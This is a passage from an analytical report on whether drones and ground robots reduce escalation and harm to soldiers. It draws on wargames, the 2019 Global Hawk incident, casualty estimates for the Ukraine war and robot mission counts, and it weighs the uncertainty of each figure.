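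Lin-Greenberg ran only seven games and did not treat them as a statistical test. Still, all three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes, and no other team did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35. The result is unlikely to be pure luck, but it comes from one scenario and one group of Americans.

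The game also left open whether people were angrier because of the deaths or because the aircraft was crewed, since the crewed version involved both. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 American military officers. Some read that the enemy had shot down a drone, and others that it had shot down a crewed aircraft whose pilot was killed, captured or rescued. They chose a response on a five-step scale, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone, even compared with the version in which the pilot was rescued. An attack on a crewed aircraft seems to provoke a stronger response even when nobody dies.

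The restraint had limits. Drone teams worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that doing nothing would make the United States look weak, and one threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. He also expected restraint to end if repeated drone losses began to hamper military operations, which would happen sooner to a country with few drones.

### More incidents, milder responses

The same restraint may encourage an enemy to shoot. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that people were more willing to attack a rival's drones if they expected little retaliation. In his book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he argues that drones make governments more willing to use force, but that each operation is less likely to grow into a wider conflict than a similar one with crewed aircraft. The book adds seven survey experiments (one with 1,609 respondents from Mechanical Turk) and case studies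 of American reconnaissance in the Cold War and of Israel's long campaign of limited strikes against its neighbours. According to a review by the political scientist Amer Alnajar, officers in one survey were five times as likely to shoot down an uncrewed Shahed 129 as a crewed Su-25 that posed an equal threat.

That number makes it possible to ask how much milder retaliation must become before drones lower the danger. The risk from each flight has two parts:

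Risk per flight = chance of a shootdown × chance that a shootdown provokes serious retaliation

If the enemy shoots down drones five times as often, the risk per flight falls only if serious retaliation after a shootdown is less than a fifth as likely. If the government also flies three times as many missions because nobody is on board, the total risk falls only if retaliation is less than a fifteenth as likely. The threefold increase is invented, and survey answers are only a rough guide to what officers would do in a real crisis.

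None of the four drone teams in the wargame recommended strikes, but four games are too few to show that the true rate is near zero. If each team had a one-in-five chance of recommending strikes, all four would still hold back about 41 percent of the time. The experiments give good reason to think that people respond more mildly to each loss, but they don't show that there is less violence overall. Alnajar likewise complained that the book never combines "more frequent" and "less escalatory" into a verdict on total violence.

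Real incidents show both effects, though none is a controlled comparison. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* notes that NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace, but when three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonia's in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing.

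Public records probably miss many drone losses. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) reports that the United States tends not to publicise lost drones, which lets it avoid responding. A captured pilot is much harder to keep secret. A researcher who compares known drone losses with known crewed losses may therefore underestimate how often drones are shot down and how often their owners do not respond.

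### Iran and the Global Hawk, June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large US Navy surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Tensions were already high because President Donald Trump had withdrawn the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement. The incident was an unplanned test of the wargame results Lin-Greenberg had published five months earlier in *Game of Drones* (2019).

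After Iran shot down an American drone, the American military prepared strikes on three Iranian sites, but Trump called them off. He wrote on Twitter the next day that a general had told him 150 people would die, and that this was not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. Trump also said, "We had nobody in the drone," and added that a crew would have made a big difference. Iran seems to have drawn the same distinction. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' air force, said that his forces could also have shot down an American patrol aircraft with 35 people on board but chose not to.

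The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concluded that the absence of a crew kept the shootdown from starting a broader war. Trump's explanation supports this, but one case can't prove it. Nobody knows how he would have responded if a crew had died, and he said the expected Iranian deaths also influenced him. His public explanation may also leave out other reasons, such as reluctance to start a war he couldn't control.

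The American government also came closer to striking than the wargame's four drone teams, none of which recommended strikes. It prepared strikes and then called them off. Price may be part of the reason, since a Predator cost about $4 million and the Global Hawk about $130 million. People who readily accept the loss of a Predator may be more troubled by the loss of a Global Hawk.

If the lack of a crew did decide the matter, most of the lives it saved were Iranian. An uncrewed aircraft directly protects its own side's pilots. It can also protect people on the other side, because shooting it down kills nobody whom its owner might want to avenge. People who count only the soldiers saved by robots can easily overlook that benefit.

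### Machines that decide, and threats made with them

People made every decision in Lin-Greenberg's games. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes an exploratory wargame in which machines had more autonomy, and it considers different mixes of people and machines on the two sides. Players varied their systems' autonomy to show how determined they were, and the systems' speed then led to unintended escalation.

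*The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), written for RAND by Burgess Laird, one of the report's authors, explains how this could happen. If one side slows its attacks to make room for talks, a person might recognise the gesture, but a weapon programmed to exploit every opening might treat the pause as a chance to attack. Fear of a sudden machine-speed attack could also push a government to strike first. These are arguments about what could happen, and a single exploratory game can't show how often it would.

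Lin-Greenberg studied the loss of drones without crews, which gives leaders less reason to retaliate, while RAND studied software that decides whether to fire, which may leave leaders no time to hold back. People still take part in most strikes in Ukraine, so Lin-Greenberg's results fit the drones used there better than RAND's do. RAND's warning becomes more relevant as weapons become more autonomous.

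Knowing that an opponent has advanced AI doesn't seem to be enough to make people escalate. In early 2023 CSIS ran crisis simulations in which it randomly varied how far a rival great power had adopted AI. *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the differences had no observable effect on players' strategies, which combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools whatever the rival's level of AI. This is compatible with RAND's result, in which escalation came from how fast the machines acted.

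More recent games have tested AI models as players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) used AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and concluded that the causes of the players' escalation were still unknown. Such games are useful for judging whether to let AI advise a government, but they don't show how people behave when both armies have replaced soldiers with machines.

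Researchers also disagree about whether threats made with machines are believable. A government that sends soldiers shows that it is willing to risk their lives, and RAND's game suggested that crewed forces may deter better for that reason. But replacing them with uncrewed forces didn't necessarily look like a weaker commitment. The political scientist Amy Zegart argued in *Cheap fights, credible threats* (2020) that drones can make threats more believable, because a government that can fight cheaply for years may persuade its enemy that it won't give up. She surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that costly signals were less convincing than theorists had assumed.

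Zegart's argument works best when only one side has this advantage. If both sides can sustain the fight, neither gains much by saying so, and the result may be the long war that Gartzke predicted.

### From a crisis to a long war

Nearly all of these studies concern a decision before a war or near its beginning. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that drones have their revolutionary effect in crises short of war. In a war like Ukraine's, commanders don't meet to decide how to respond to each lost drone. Milder retaliation may prevent some crises from becoming wars, but the experiments don't measure how long a war lasts or how many people are hurt each month. Alnajar noted that the book's case studies end in May 2022, before Russia's campaign of Shahed attacks on Ukrainian cities.

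The choice of participants also limits the findings. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* presents a newer experiment in several countries and notes that earlier experiments used almost only American respondents and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have raised approval. People who live within range of enemy drones could answer very differently.

Few of the experiments deal with harm to civilians, and those few measure attitudes towards it. In one of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, all respondents read about the same civilian deaths, but those who had first read that the weapons were accurate expressed more disappointment and regret. In another, support fell when an attack plan took less care to distinguish civilians from fighters. This mattered more to respondents than how directly the target threatened the United States. Greater accuracy may therefore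 lead voters to demand more care, which would work against the temptation to strike more often.

Respondents worried less about civilians when an American was piloting the aircraft than when it was a drone, although the story said the insurgents couldn't attack the aircraft and the civilian toll was the same. Walsh and Schulzke inferred that Americans might care less about civilian deaths if their opponents acquired accurate weapons that could hit American forces or territory. When both sides have drones, each side already faces that danger, and its public may therefore tolerate more civilian deaths than these respondents did.

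## Casualty estimates: soldiers in Ukraine as both armies filled the front with drones

Two CSIS estimates, published in January and July 2026, cover both armies in Ukraine and are the best evidence on what happens to soldiers who spend months within reach of enemy drones.

### Two estimates, six months apart

The first report, CSIS's *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine*, combined the institute's own analysis with British government estimates, interviews with officials, and data on Russian deaths from the BBC and the independent Russian news site Mediazona, as PBS reported. CSIS warned that wartime figures are imprecise. Its July report updated the totals. Both reports count the missing as casualties.

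| | February 2022 to December 2025 | February 2022 to June 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian casualties | Nearly 1.2 million | About 1.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Russian deaths | 275,000–325,000 | 400,000–450,000 | 125,000 |
| Ukrainian casualties | 500,000–600,000 | 525,000–625,000 | 25,000 |
| Ukrainian deaths | 100,000–140,000 | 125,000–150,000 | 10,000–25,000 |

Subtracting the first report's totals from the second's gives about 33,000 Russian and 4,000 Ukrainian casualties a month in early 2026. That is a ratio of about 8 to 1, in line with CSIS's estimate of nearly 8 to 1 for the first half of 2026. For much of the war, the ratio had been between 2 to 1 and 3 to 1.

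Nearly all of that change came from the Ukrainian side. CSIS put Russian casualties at nearly 35,000 a month in 2025 and 30,000 to 34,000 a month in 2026, so they held steady or fell slightly. Ukrainian casualties had averaged 11,000 to 13,000 a month from the invasion to the end of 2025. If they really dropped to 4,000, Ukraine was taking about a third as many casualties as before, while fighting an enemy with more drones than ever. Of all the casualty figures, this one most strongly supports the idea that using machines reduces harm to soldiers.

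This ratio is also uncertain, because each Ukrainian casualty range is 100,000 wide and the change between the two reports is only 25,000. If CSIS rounded these totals to the nearest 25,000, the true increase could be anything up to 50,000, and at 50,000 the ratio would be 4 to 1. The lower estimate of Ukrainian deaths also rose by 25,000, as much as the estimate of all Ukrainian casualties. Read literally, this would mean that every new casualty died. More probably, CSIS also revised its estimate of earlier deaths.

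In June 2025 CSIS put Ukrainian losses at 400,000 killed and wounded, according to Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, July 15, 2026* (2026). Subtracting that from the January figures gives 100,000 to 200,000 Ukrainian casualties in about seven months, followed by only 25,000 in the next six. The January total also included missing soldiers, which explains some of the first increase. Even so, casualties are unlikely to have fallen that steeply, so revisions to the estimates probably account for part of the difference.

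Other sources don't narrow the range much. Russia Matters lists several estimates of Ukrainian deaths, including 55,000 from Zelenskyy in February 2026 and 140,000 from the BBC two months earlier. A marked fall in Ukrainian casualties in early 2026 is plausible, but the 8 to 1 figure is much less certain.

### How many Russians have died

CSIS's estimate of Russian deaths rose by 125,000, while its estimate of total Russian casualties rose by about 200,000. If all the added deaths were among the new casualties, roughly 62 percent of those casualties died. In the January report, deaths made up about a quarter of all Russian casualties. Either Russian soldiers had suddenly become far more likely to die when hit, or CSIS had raised its estimate of how many died in earlier years.

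There is good evidence that part of the increase comes from revised estimates of earlier deaths. In May 2026 Mediazona and Meduza, an exiled Russian news outlet, estimated from inheritance records that 352,000 Russian soldiers had died by late December 2025. CSIS's highest figure for the same date was 325,000. Starting from 352,000, CSIS's July range implies 48,000 to 98,000 new deaths in six months. The midpoint is about 12,000 deaths a month, or 37 percent of new casualties. About 52,000 of the 125,000 extra deaths would then have occurred in earlier years.

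A much larger source appeared in November 2026. Hackers broke into Rosstat, Russia's state statistics agency, and gave journalists anonymised records of almost all deaths registered in Russia since the start of 2021. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) describes how its reporters checked the data against their own list of names, inheritance records, court rulings and statistics Rosstat had already published, and concluded that the records were genuine. According to The Moscow Times' *New Analysis of Rosstat Leak Puts Russian Military Death Toll at 490K* (2026), Mediazona and Meduza identified military deaths by where and how people had died and by signs of military service. They counted 490,000 by the end of September.

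Other newsrooms reached similar totals, between 474,000 and 499,000, according to Meduza's *A leak from Russia’s federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026). They all worked from the same leak, so their agreement mainly shows that they sorted the records in similar ways. Their estimates of deaths not yet registered differed more. The outlet iStories put the full toll at 611,000, excluding people whom a court had declared dead. Novaya Gazeta Europe estimated 670,000, and Meduza more than 720,000. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told reporters to disregard such figures because only the Defence Ministry may release them, Meduza (2026) reported. The ministry last released figures in September 2022.

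| Source | Russian military dead | As of |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, January report | 275,000–325,000 | December 2025 |
| Mediazona and Meduza, from inheritance records | 352,000 | December 2025 |
| CSIS, July report | 400,000–450,000 | June 2026 |
| Mediazona and BBC, confirmed names | 286,000 | November 2026 |
| Mediazona and Meduza, registered deaths | 490,000 | September 2026 |
| Three newsrooms, including unregistered deaths | 611,000 to more than 720,000 | Autumn 2026 |

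The list of names is the most certain of these but the least complete. Volunteers build it from relatives' posts, local news and official statements, and Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026) acknowledges that many deaths never become public. The registered deaths fit the July CSIS estimate fairly well, allowing for three more months of fighting after June. The fuller estimates are too high to fit. If soldiers kept dying at the pace implied by the two CSIS reports, the July range would rise to 460,000–515,000 by the end of September, about 100,000 below even the lowest of those estimates.

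A monthly death rate cannot be calculated from these totals. Subtracting the May estimate from Meduza's new one gives 368,000 deaths in nine months, or 41,000 a month. That rate is higher than CSIS's figure for killed, wounded and missing combined, so much of the increase must come from counting earlier deaths, especially among the missing, whom the May estimate largely left out.

Registration delays can also distort the trend in deaths. The hacker group Silent Crow calculated in *Russia's combat losses in the data of Rosstat* that 46 percent of deaths from early 2024 reached the register within 30 days, but only 21 percent of those from late 2025. Counting deaths by the date they happened therefore makes recent months look safer than they were. Counting them by the date they were registered can make recent months look deadlier, because Russia has made it easier to declare missing soldiers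 dead and is now registering older cases. Hancock (2026) reported on the first batch of records in *Official Data Shows 450,000 Russians Killed in War, Death Rate Accelerating*. The acceleration may be real, but faster paperwork would produce much the same pattern.

### Crossing the kill zone

A soldier has to cross the kill zone to reach the front. Reconnaissance drones watch the roads and tree lines, and when one spots movement, a pilot sends an FPV drone. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers ten kilometres in six minutes, while a soldier on foot covers less than half a kilometre in that time.

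In January CSIS found that vehicles struggled to move within 15 kilometres of the front and that infantry had to march the last 10 to 15 kilometres. In July it put the kill zone at 20 to 40 kilometres. The zone may have grown, but 15 kilometres on each side of the front already makes a belt 30 kilometres wide, which is within the July range.

Even a small danger on each kilometre adds up over the long walk. If a soldier had a 3 percent chance of being hit on each kilometre, the chance of walking 15 kilometres unhurt would be 0.97 to the 15th power, or about 63 percent, so about 37 of every 100 soldiers would be hit before reaching their position. At 1 percent per kilometre, about 14 would be hit. The 3 and 1 percent figures are invented, but they show why both armies try to make as few crossings as they can.

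A defending army can make fewer trips across exposed ground, because its soldiers can stay under cover for weeks and robots can bring some of their supplies. An army that attacks on foot has to send new soldiers across for each attack, and they must keep moving after they arrive. Russian commanders often order small squads forward to draw fire and reveal where the Ukrainians are. Other soldiers then attack the positions that opened fire, and drones, artillery and glide bombs follow. Sending six soldiers at a time avoids losing a whole column at once, but Ukrainian forces spot and hit many of them on the way.

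Russia has gained little ground for these losses. In 2025 it suffered about 415,000 casualties and took 4,831 square kilometres of Ukraine, or 86 casualties for each square kilometre. In April and May 2026 it suffered roughly 60,000 more casualties and lost a net total of about 400 square kilometres.

### Why more of the wounded die

Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, told the Kyiv Independent (*A grim record?*) that large conventional wars usually produce three to five wounded soldiers for each one killed. Zelenskyy said in March 2026 that 62 percent of Russian losses were now killed and 38 percent wounded. A source in the president's office said the share of deaths had been about 35 percent until 2025. Paul Heslop, an adviser with the UN Mine Action Service, said in UN News' *Civilian dangers multiply as drones transform Ukraine’s battlefield* that about one casualty in four normally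 dies, but in Ukraine about three in four now do.

Both parts of a casualty's chance of survival have probably got worse. If k is the share who die at once and d is the share of the others who die before proper treatment, then:

Share who die = k + (1 − k) × d

If 20 percent of casualties die at once and 10 percent of the rest die later, 28 percent die in all. Deadlier weapons alone would raise that total to 62 percent only if 58 percent died at once. Worse evacuation alone would do so only if more than half of those who survived the first blast died later.

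An FPV drone can raise the first share because the pilot steers it into a person, often with enough explosive to kill outright. In the Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine’s drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive*, Oleksandr Potapov, the chief medical officer of a Ukrainian battalion, contrasted this with artillery, saying that before 2024 luck determined whether shell fragments hit a soldier. He attributed about 90 percent of current injuries to FPV drones.

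The same drones then keep rescuers away. Vehicles often can't get within 10 to 20 kilometres of the most forward positions, so soldiers have to carry the casualty slowly and in the open. This gives a Russian drone pilot several targets at once. A medic with the callsign Winnie said that Russian troops listen to Ukrainian radio and send a swarm of drones when they hear the word "evacuation". The wounded wait for hours or days, sometimes more than a month. Soldiers can use a tourniquet on a bleeding arm or leg but not on a chest wound. Winnie estimated that 80 percent of the wounded who might have survived with timely evacuation died at the front.

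That is one medic's impression of his own sector, but others describe the same pattern. Potapov said that most of the soldiers who reach his treatment point have only light injuries, because the badly hurt die first. A researcher who studied only hospital patients could therefore conclude that wounds had become milder. Delay also harms survivors. Kostiantyn Humeniuk, the chief surgeon of Ukraine's medical forces, told CEPA, a research institute in Washington, that up to 85 percent of patients with tourniquet syndrome, the damage caused by leaving a tourniquet on too long, needed an amputation. In a count of killed and wounded, these patients are in the same category as soldiers with minor injuries.

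The mechanism is much better supported than the numbers. The 62 percent figure comes from the intelligence services of Ukraine, a party to the war, and the Kyiv Independent couldn't verify it. Ukrainian analysts can also see deaths more easily than light wounds. If a drone films a soldier who is hit and lies still, they can count a death, but they may miss a lightly wounded soldier who crawls into a cellar. Heslop gave no source for his figure and didn't say whether it covered one army or both.

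The two CSIS reports also imply that about 62 percent of new Russian casualties died. This may not independently confirm the Ukrainian assessments, because some of those deaths probably happened earlier and CSIS may have used the same assessments. The Rosstat leak makes the timing of the deaths even harder to judge. At the usual pace, CSIS's casualty total would have reached about 1.5 million by the end of September 2026. If 720,000 Russian soldiers had died by then, deaths would make up nearly half of all Russian casualties in the war. That would mean either that wounded Russians already had poor chances of survival well before 2026, or that CSIS has missed many of the wounded.

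Deaths make up about 24 percent of CSIS's total for Ukrainian casualties, close to the historical norm. Melnyk, a former Ukrainian defence official, told the Kyiv Independent that the two armies differ because soldiers in a defensive position have better cover and are easier to treat than soldiers who keep advancing. He also thought Russian commanders were less willing to risk people to rescue the wounded. But the Ukrainian medics' accounts suggest that 24 percent may be out of date for their army too, because it includes years when ambulances could still get close to the front.

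### Drone crews, drivers and medics

Some of the danger has moved to people who used to work behind the fighting. Russia's Rubikon centre hunts drone crews, since killing one pilot can prevent many strikes. Neither army publishes how many pilots it has lost, so outsiders cannot compare a pilot's risk with a rifleman's.

Drivers are in a similar position. CEPA repeated a claim from Russian channels that 65 percent of Ukrainian losses occur behind the front line, around 20 kilometres back, where supplies move. Russia has an interest in making Ukraine's rear look unsafe, and no published data supports the claim. Even if true, it doesn't mean drivers face more danger than infantry. If 80 percent of the soldiers within range work behind the line and suffer 65 percent of the losses, a soldier at the front is still about twice as likely to be hit as one behind it.

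The only evidence on medics is testimony, but the accounts agree. Ukrainian medics told CEPA that they remove red crosses because the symbol attracts attacks, and one doctor said that a marked ambulance would be hit within 15 minutes. Winnie said that Russian drones find casualty collection points within hours, however often the Ukrainians move them. MedGlobal's *Drones & Scalpels*, based on the medical charity's work in Ukraine from 2022 to 2025, also found that attacks on ambulances and first responders delayed evacuations. When drones kill a medic or keep one away, soldiers who needed treatment may die. Casualty records would list these soldiers as infantry losses, which hides part of the effect of attacking medics.

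### Did drones cause the change?

CSIS attributed the rise in the casualty ratio largely to Ukraine's use of drones, including strikes on Russian supply lines. Since Russian casualties did not rise, drones can explain the new ratio only if they reduced Ukrainian casualties. They could have done so by taking over infantry jobs, or by destroying Russian guns, crews and supplies before they could be used.

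Russian tactics explain why Russia loses so many soldiers, but they don't explain the change. Russia was already sending small squads forward on foot in 2025, when CSIS put the ratio at 2 or 2.5 to 1. The defender's advantage doesn't explain the change either, since CSIS dates it to 2023. That advantage is also older than drones. Russia's recent offensives have moved at about the speed of the Battle of the Somme in 1916, when trenches, machine guns and artillery were enough to stop an army. In early 2026 Ukraine was also attacking more than before, retaking about 400 square kilometres in the south, so its casualties should have gone up if defending were the whole explanation.

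Russia's loss of Starlink access fits the timing better, and CSIS thought it had helped Ukrainian counterattacks. An army that can't relay its drone footage will hit fewer people. The loss could therefore have lowered Ukrainian casualties without any change in Ukraine's own machines, and the published figures can't be used to separate its effect from theirs.

Ukraine also has fewer infantry to lose. Phillips O'Brien, a professor of strategic studies at St Andrews, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine is deliberately reducing the number of soldiers at the front. But its units are struggling to replace their casualties, so some positions may be thinly held because nobody is available. Drones make a thin line easier to hold in either case. To work out how many casualties drones prevented, a researcher would need to know how many soldiers each army exposed each month, and neither army publishes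 that number.

Local figures vary widely. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, cited British intelligence for a ratio of 27 Russians killed for each Ukrainian soldier lost at one point in the fighting for Kupiansk, where Ukraine was clearing Russian groups out of the city. A few battles like that could change a national average even if little changed along the rest of the front.

The evidence is better on which weapons strike Russian soldiers, though the estimates still conflict. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that drones had killed or wounded 156,735 Russians between December 2025 and April 2026. That is about 31,000 a month, nearly as many as CSIS counts from all causes. Melnyk's estimate that drones cause 70 to 80 percent of casualties would mean 21,000 to 27,000 a month. By either estimate, drones now cause most Russian casualties.

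As drones spread, they seem to have taken over from artillery without increasing monthly casualties. Western officials cited by Russia Matters put Russian casualties at 430,000 in 2024, or about 36,000 a month, slightly more than in 2025 or early 2026. One possible reason is that the number of soldiers Russia can send limits the number it can lose. CSIS estimated that Russia recruits about 27,000 soldiers a month, already fewer than its casualties. Deadlier weapons may therefore slow Russia's attack more than they increase its casualties.

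Taken at face value, the CSIS figures put the two armies' combined casualties at about 37,000 a month in early 2026. That is about a fifth lower than the sum of Russia's 2025 rate and Ukraine's average up to then, which is 46,000 to 48,000 a month. Combined deaths, however, could have stayed level at about 10,000 a month if the May estimate of earlier Russian deaths is right, and they more than doubled if the whole increase in CSIS's estimate happened in 2026.

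## Mission records: ground robots sent in place of soldiers

Ukraine's falling casualties could have several causes, but each delivery by robot is a trip across the kill zone that a soldier might have made. Ukraine's Defence Ministry counts these trips every month. Robots completed just over 2,900 missions in November 2025, according to dev.ua's *The Defense Forces completed over 9,000 missions using NRC in March* (2026). The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал reports the ministry's figures for 2026 in *Украинские военные установили рекорд по применению НРК* (2026).

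| Month, 2026 | Robot missions | Change from previous month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | |
| February | 7,960 | +6% |
| March | 9,072 | +14% |
| April | 11,028 | +22% |
| May | 14,059 | +27% |
| June | 16,663 | +19% |
| July | 19,935 | +20% |
| August | 25,136 | +26% |
| September | 28,491 | +13% |
| October | 31,398 | +10% |

The total for the ten months is 171,253 missions. Bidochko (2026) reported in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that it had passed 100,000 by 20 August. In October, robots completed a mission about every 85 seconds.

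### What the robots carry

Trucks bring supplies to depots well behind the front. Pickups and then motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles take them closer, and soldiers carry them the last stretch on foot. Robots mostly take over where ordinary vehicles can no longer go. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a whole battalion of ground robots, Bidochko found that about 95 percent of robot tasks were supply or evacuation and only 2 percent were combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025. A year later, they delivered 300 tons in a month.

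Robots also carry out up to 90 percent of deliveries in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment. A battalion commander put their share of front-line logistics across the Third Army Corps at about 80 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). These units are among the army's keenest users of robots, so their shares are probably well above its average.

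Bidochko concluded that the robots mainly take over labour and don't make the army more lethal. That fits the work they do, but along with food and water they carry ammunition and drone batteries, which Ukrainian soldiers use against Russians. A delivery can therefore make a Ukrainian porter safer while putting Russian soldiers in more danger. The Belarusian news site Хартия'97 reported in *Украина в четыре раза увеличила число миссий наземных роботов на фронте* (2026) that Ukraine claimed 68,000 Russian losses in November 2026, the highest monthly figure of the war. Nobody has shown that supply robots contributed to that rise, but their spread has not coincided with less harm to Russian soldiers.

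### Seven robots for one soldier

One Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. The army lost six robots trying to reach him. The seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive.

As an exchange of machines this was a disaster, since Ukraine lost six and gained nothing from the enemy. As an exchange of risk it was a good one, because the only person in danger on the route was the soldier himself. Suppose a four-person team had gone instead, with every member hit whenever an attempt failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

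Expected rescuers hit for each soldier saved = 4 × (1 − p) / p

With a one-in-seven chance of success, the expected loss is 24 rescuers for each soldier saved. It falls below one rescuer only when the chance of success is above 80 percent. An army that sends robots can accept much worse odds and still lose nobody else.

The robots probably saved one life. They should not also be credited with saving 24 rescuers, because almost any commander would have stopped sending teams after losing one or two. Without the robots, the soldier would most likely have stayed where he was, since people on foot could not have saved him without unacceptable losses. The six lost robots also had other uses. If their loss meant that soldiers had to carry supplies somewhere else, the risk to those soldiers should be counted too.

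### Who is safer in a robot evacuation

Robot evacuation benefits rescuers most, because the patient still has to cross the same ground, sometimes slowly. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot called a Bizon travelled about 12 kilometres each way to fetch a wounded soldier from a place commanders considered too exposed and heavily mined for an ordinary vehicle. The round trip took 12 hours, an average of about 2 kilometres an hour, slower than walking. An FPV drone hit the robot and its operators briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived.

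Losing the connection is especially dangerous when a robot is carrying a wounded person, because it may stop in the open, whereas a stretcher team can run for cover. Small Wars Journal's *The Robot Medics of Ukraine's Frontline* (2025) reported that units were trying several radio, mobile and satellite links in parallel to keep robots connected. They also avoided daylight and used artillery and drones to distract the enemy. Self-driving navigation is another possible solution.

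A robot company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal that the company had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one through an operator's mistake and one to an FPV drone. The rescue in which six robots were lost shows that the odds can be much worse close to Russian positions. A patient's chances therefore depend on the route and on how long an evacuation by people would take, if one could happen at all. The Small Wars Journal article also describes three wounded soldiers who were stranded for more than a month before robots brought them out.

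Evacuation figures also include soldiers who were already dead. Ukraine's National Guard used drones and robots to deliver almost 6,200 tonnes of cargo and bring back 499 soldiers, some of them dead, according to *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів* (2026), from the state news agency Укрінформ. Recovering a body with a robot can still protect the soldiers who would otherwise have gone to retrieve it.

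### Attacks without infantry

Robots also attack positions, though rarely. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade carried out what Bidochko described as the country's first fully robotised operation with ground drones. In May 2026 the 100th Mechanised Brigade attacked with three robots. One distracted the defenders while another carried 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter. In July an uncrewed boat landed an armed robot on the Kinburn Spit, on the Black Sea coast, where Ukrainian commandos had gone ashore two years earlier.

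A much larger attack followed near Lyman, in Donetsk region. Russian Telegram channels reported that Ukraine's Third Army Corps had sent 28 armed robots, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Two had automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried two anti-tank weapons each, and eight were explosive vehicles meant to blow up at the Russian positions. The channels said Russian forces repelled the attack. 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) reports that the Russian forces used FPV drones and dropped munitions, and that no Ukrainian infantry took part.

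The two sides did not face equal danger. The Russians holding the positions were within range of grenade launchers, 36 anti-tank rounds and eight large bombs. The Ukrainians steering the robots were probably far away. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report, describes operators from the same corps working at screens in a command centre in Kharkiv region. Mechanics and the crews who bring robots to their starting points have to work closer to the front. The Russian drone pilots were also some distance from the robots they hit. If the drones stopped every robot before it fired, the battle may have hurt nobody, but neither Defense Express nor 24 Канал gives a figure for Russian casualties.

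Soldiers would almost certainly have died in an infantry assault through the same drones, but Ukraine might not have ordered one. A commander who risks only machines can attack where sending soldiers would be reckless, and can try again after a failure. Axe (2026) expected this in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. Robot attacks may therefore increase the number of assaults as well as replace some that infantry would have made. Each added assault puts Russian soldiers in danger without sparing any Ukrainian infantry.

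Robots also can't clear a trench or a building as infantry can, so people still have to go forward to take and hold a position. Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, told Reuters that infantry now did only a tenth of the tasks it had done before drones were a constant threat. The corps wanted to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026.

At least two Russians have surrendered to robots from the corps' specialist unit, NC13, according to its deputy commander. That is a small number, but in those cases the robots may have protected people on both sides.

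### When the enemy destroys the robots

Ground robots protect soldiers only while the robots last. Ukraine says its attacks on Russian supply robots have forced Russia to put soldiers and armoured vehicles back on supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). If so, destroying the robots is exposing more Russian soldiers to Ukrainian drones. A battle in which both sides hit only robots can in this way lead to more human casualties soon afterwards.

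In a hypothetical example, an army needs 1,000 supply trips a month. Robots make 900 and soldiers make 100. Each soldier's trip has a 5 percent chance of one casualty, so about five soldiers are casualties every month. The enemy then destroys half the robots in attacks aimed only at machines, and the army can't replace them. Soldiers now have to make 550 trips a month, and their casualties rise to about 28.

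The size of the real effect is unknown, and even the number of destroyed robots is in doubt. Ukraine's drone units destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and late November 2026, according to Укрінформ's *Підрозділи безпілотних систем цьогоріч уразили понад 4000 російських НРК* (2026). The Ukrainian General Staff's tally on 23 November was only 3,213, although it covers the whole war since 2022 and so should be larger. Some of the gap may come from robots that were disabled but not destroyed, or that two units both reported. Even with an accurate tally, we would not know how many Russian soldiers went back to carrying supplies, because that depends on how many robots Russia had left and how quickly it replaced the ones it lost.

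Ukraine could face the same reversal. Its goal of 50,000 new robots in a year is about 4,200 a month. At October's pace of missions, that would replace losses of roughly 13 robots per 100 completed missions. The company in the 92nd Brigade lost about three per 100, so Ukraine seems to have a margin, provided it reaches its production goal and Russia doesn't get much better at hunting robots.

### From missions to lives

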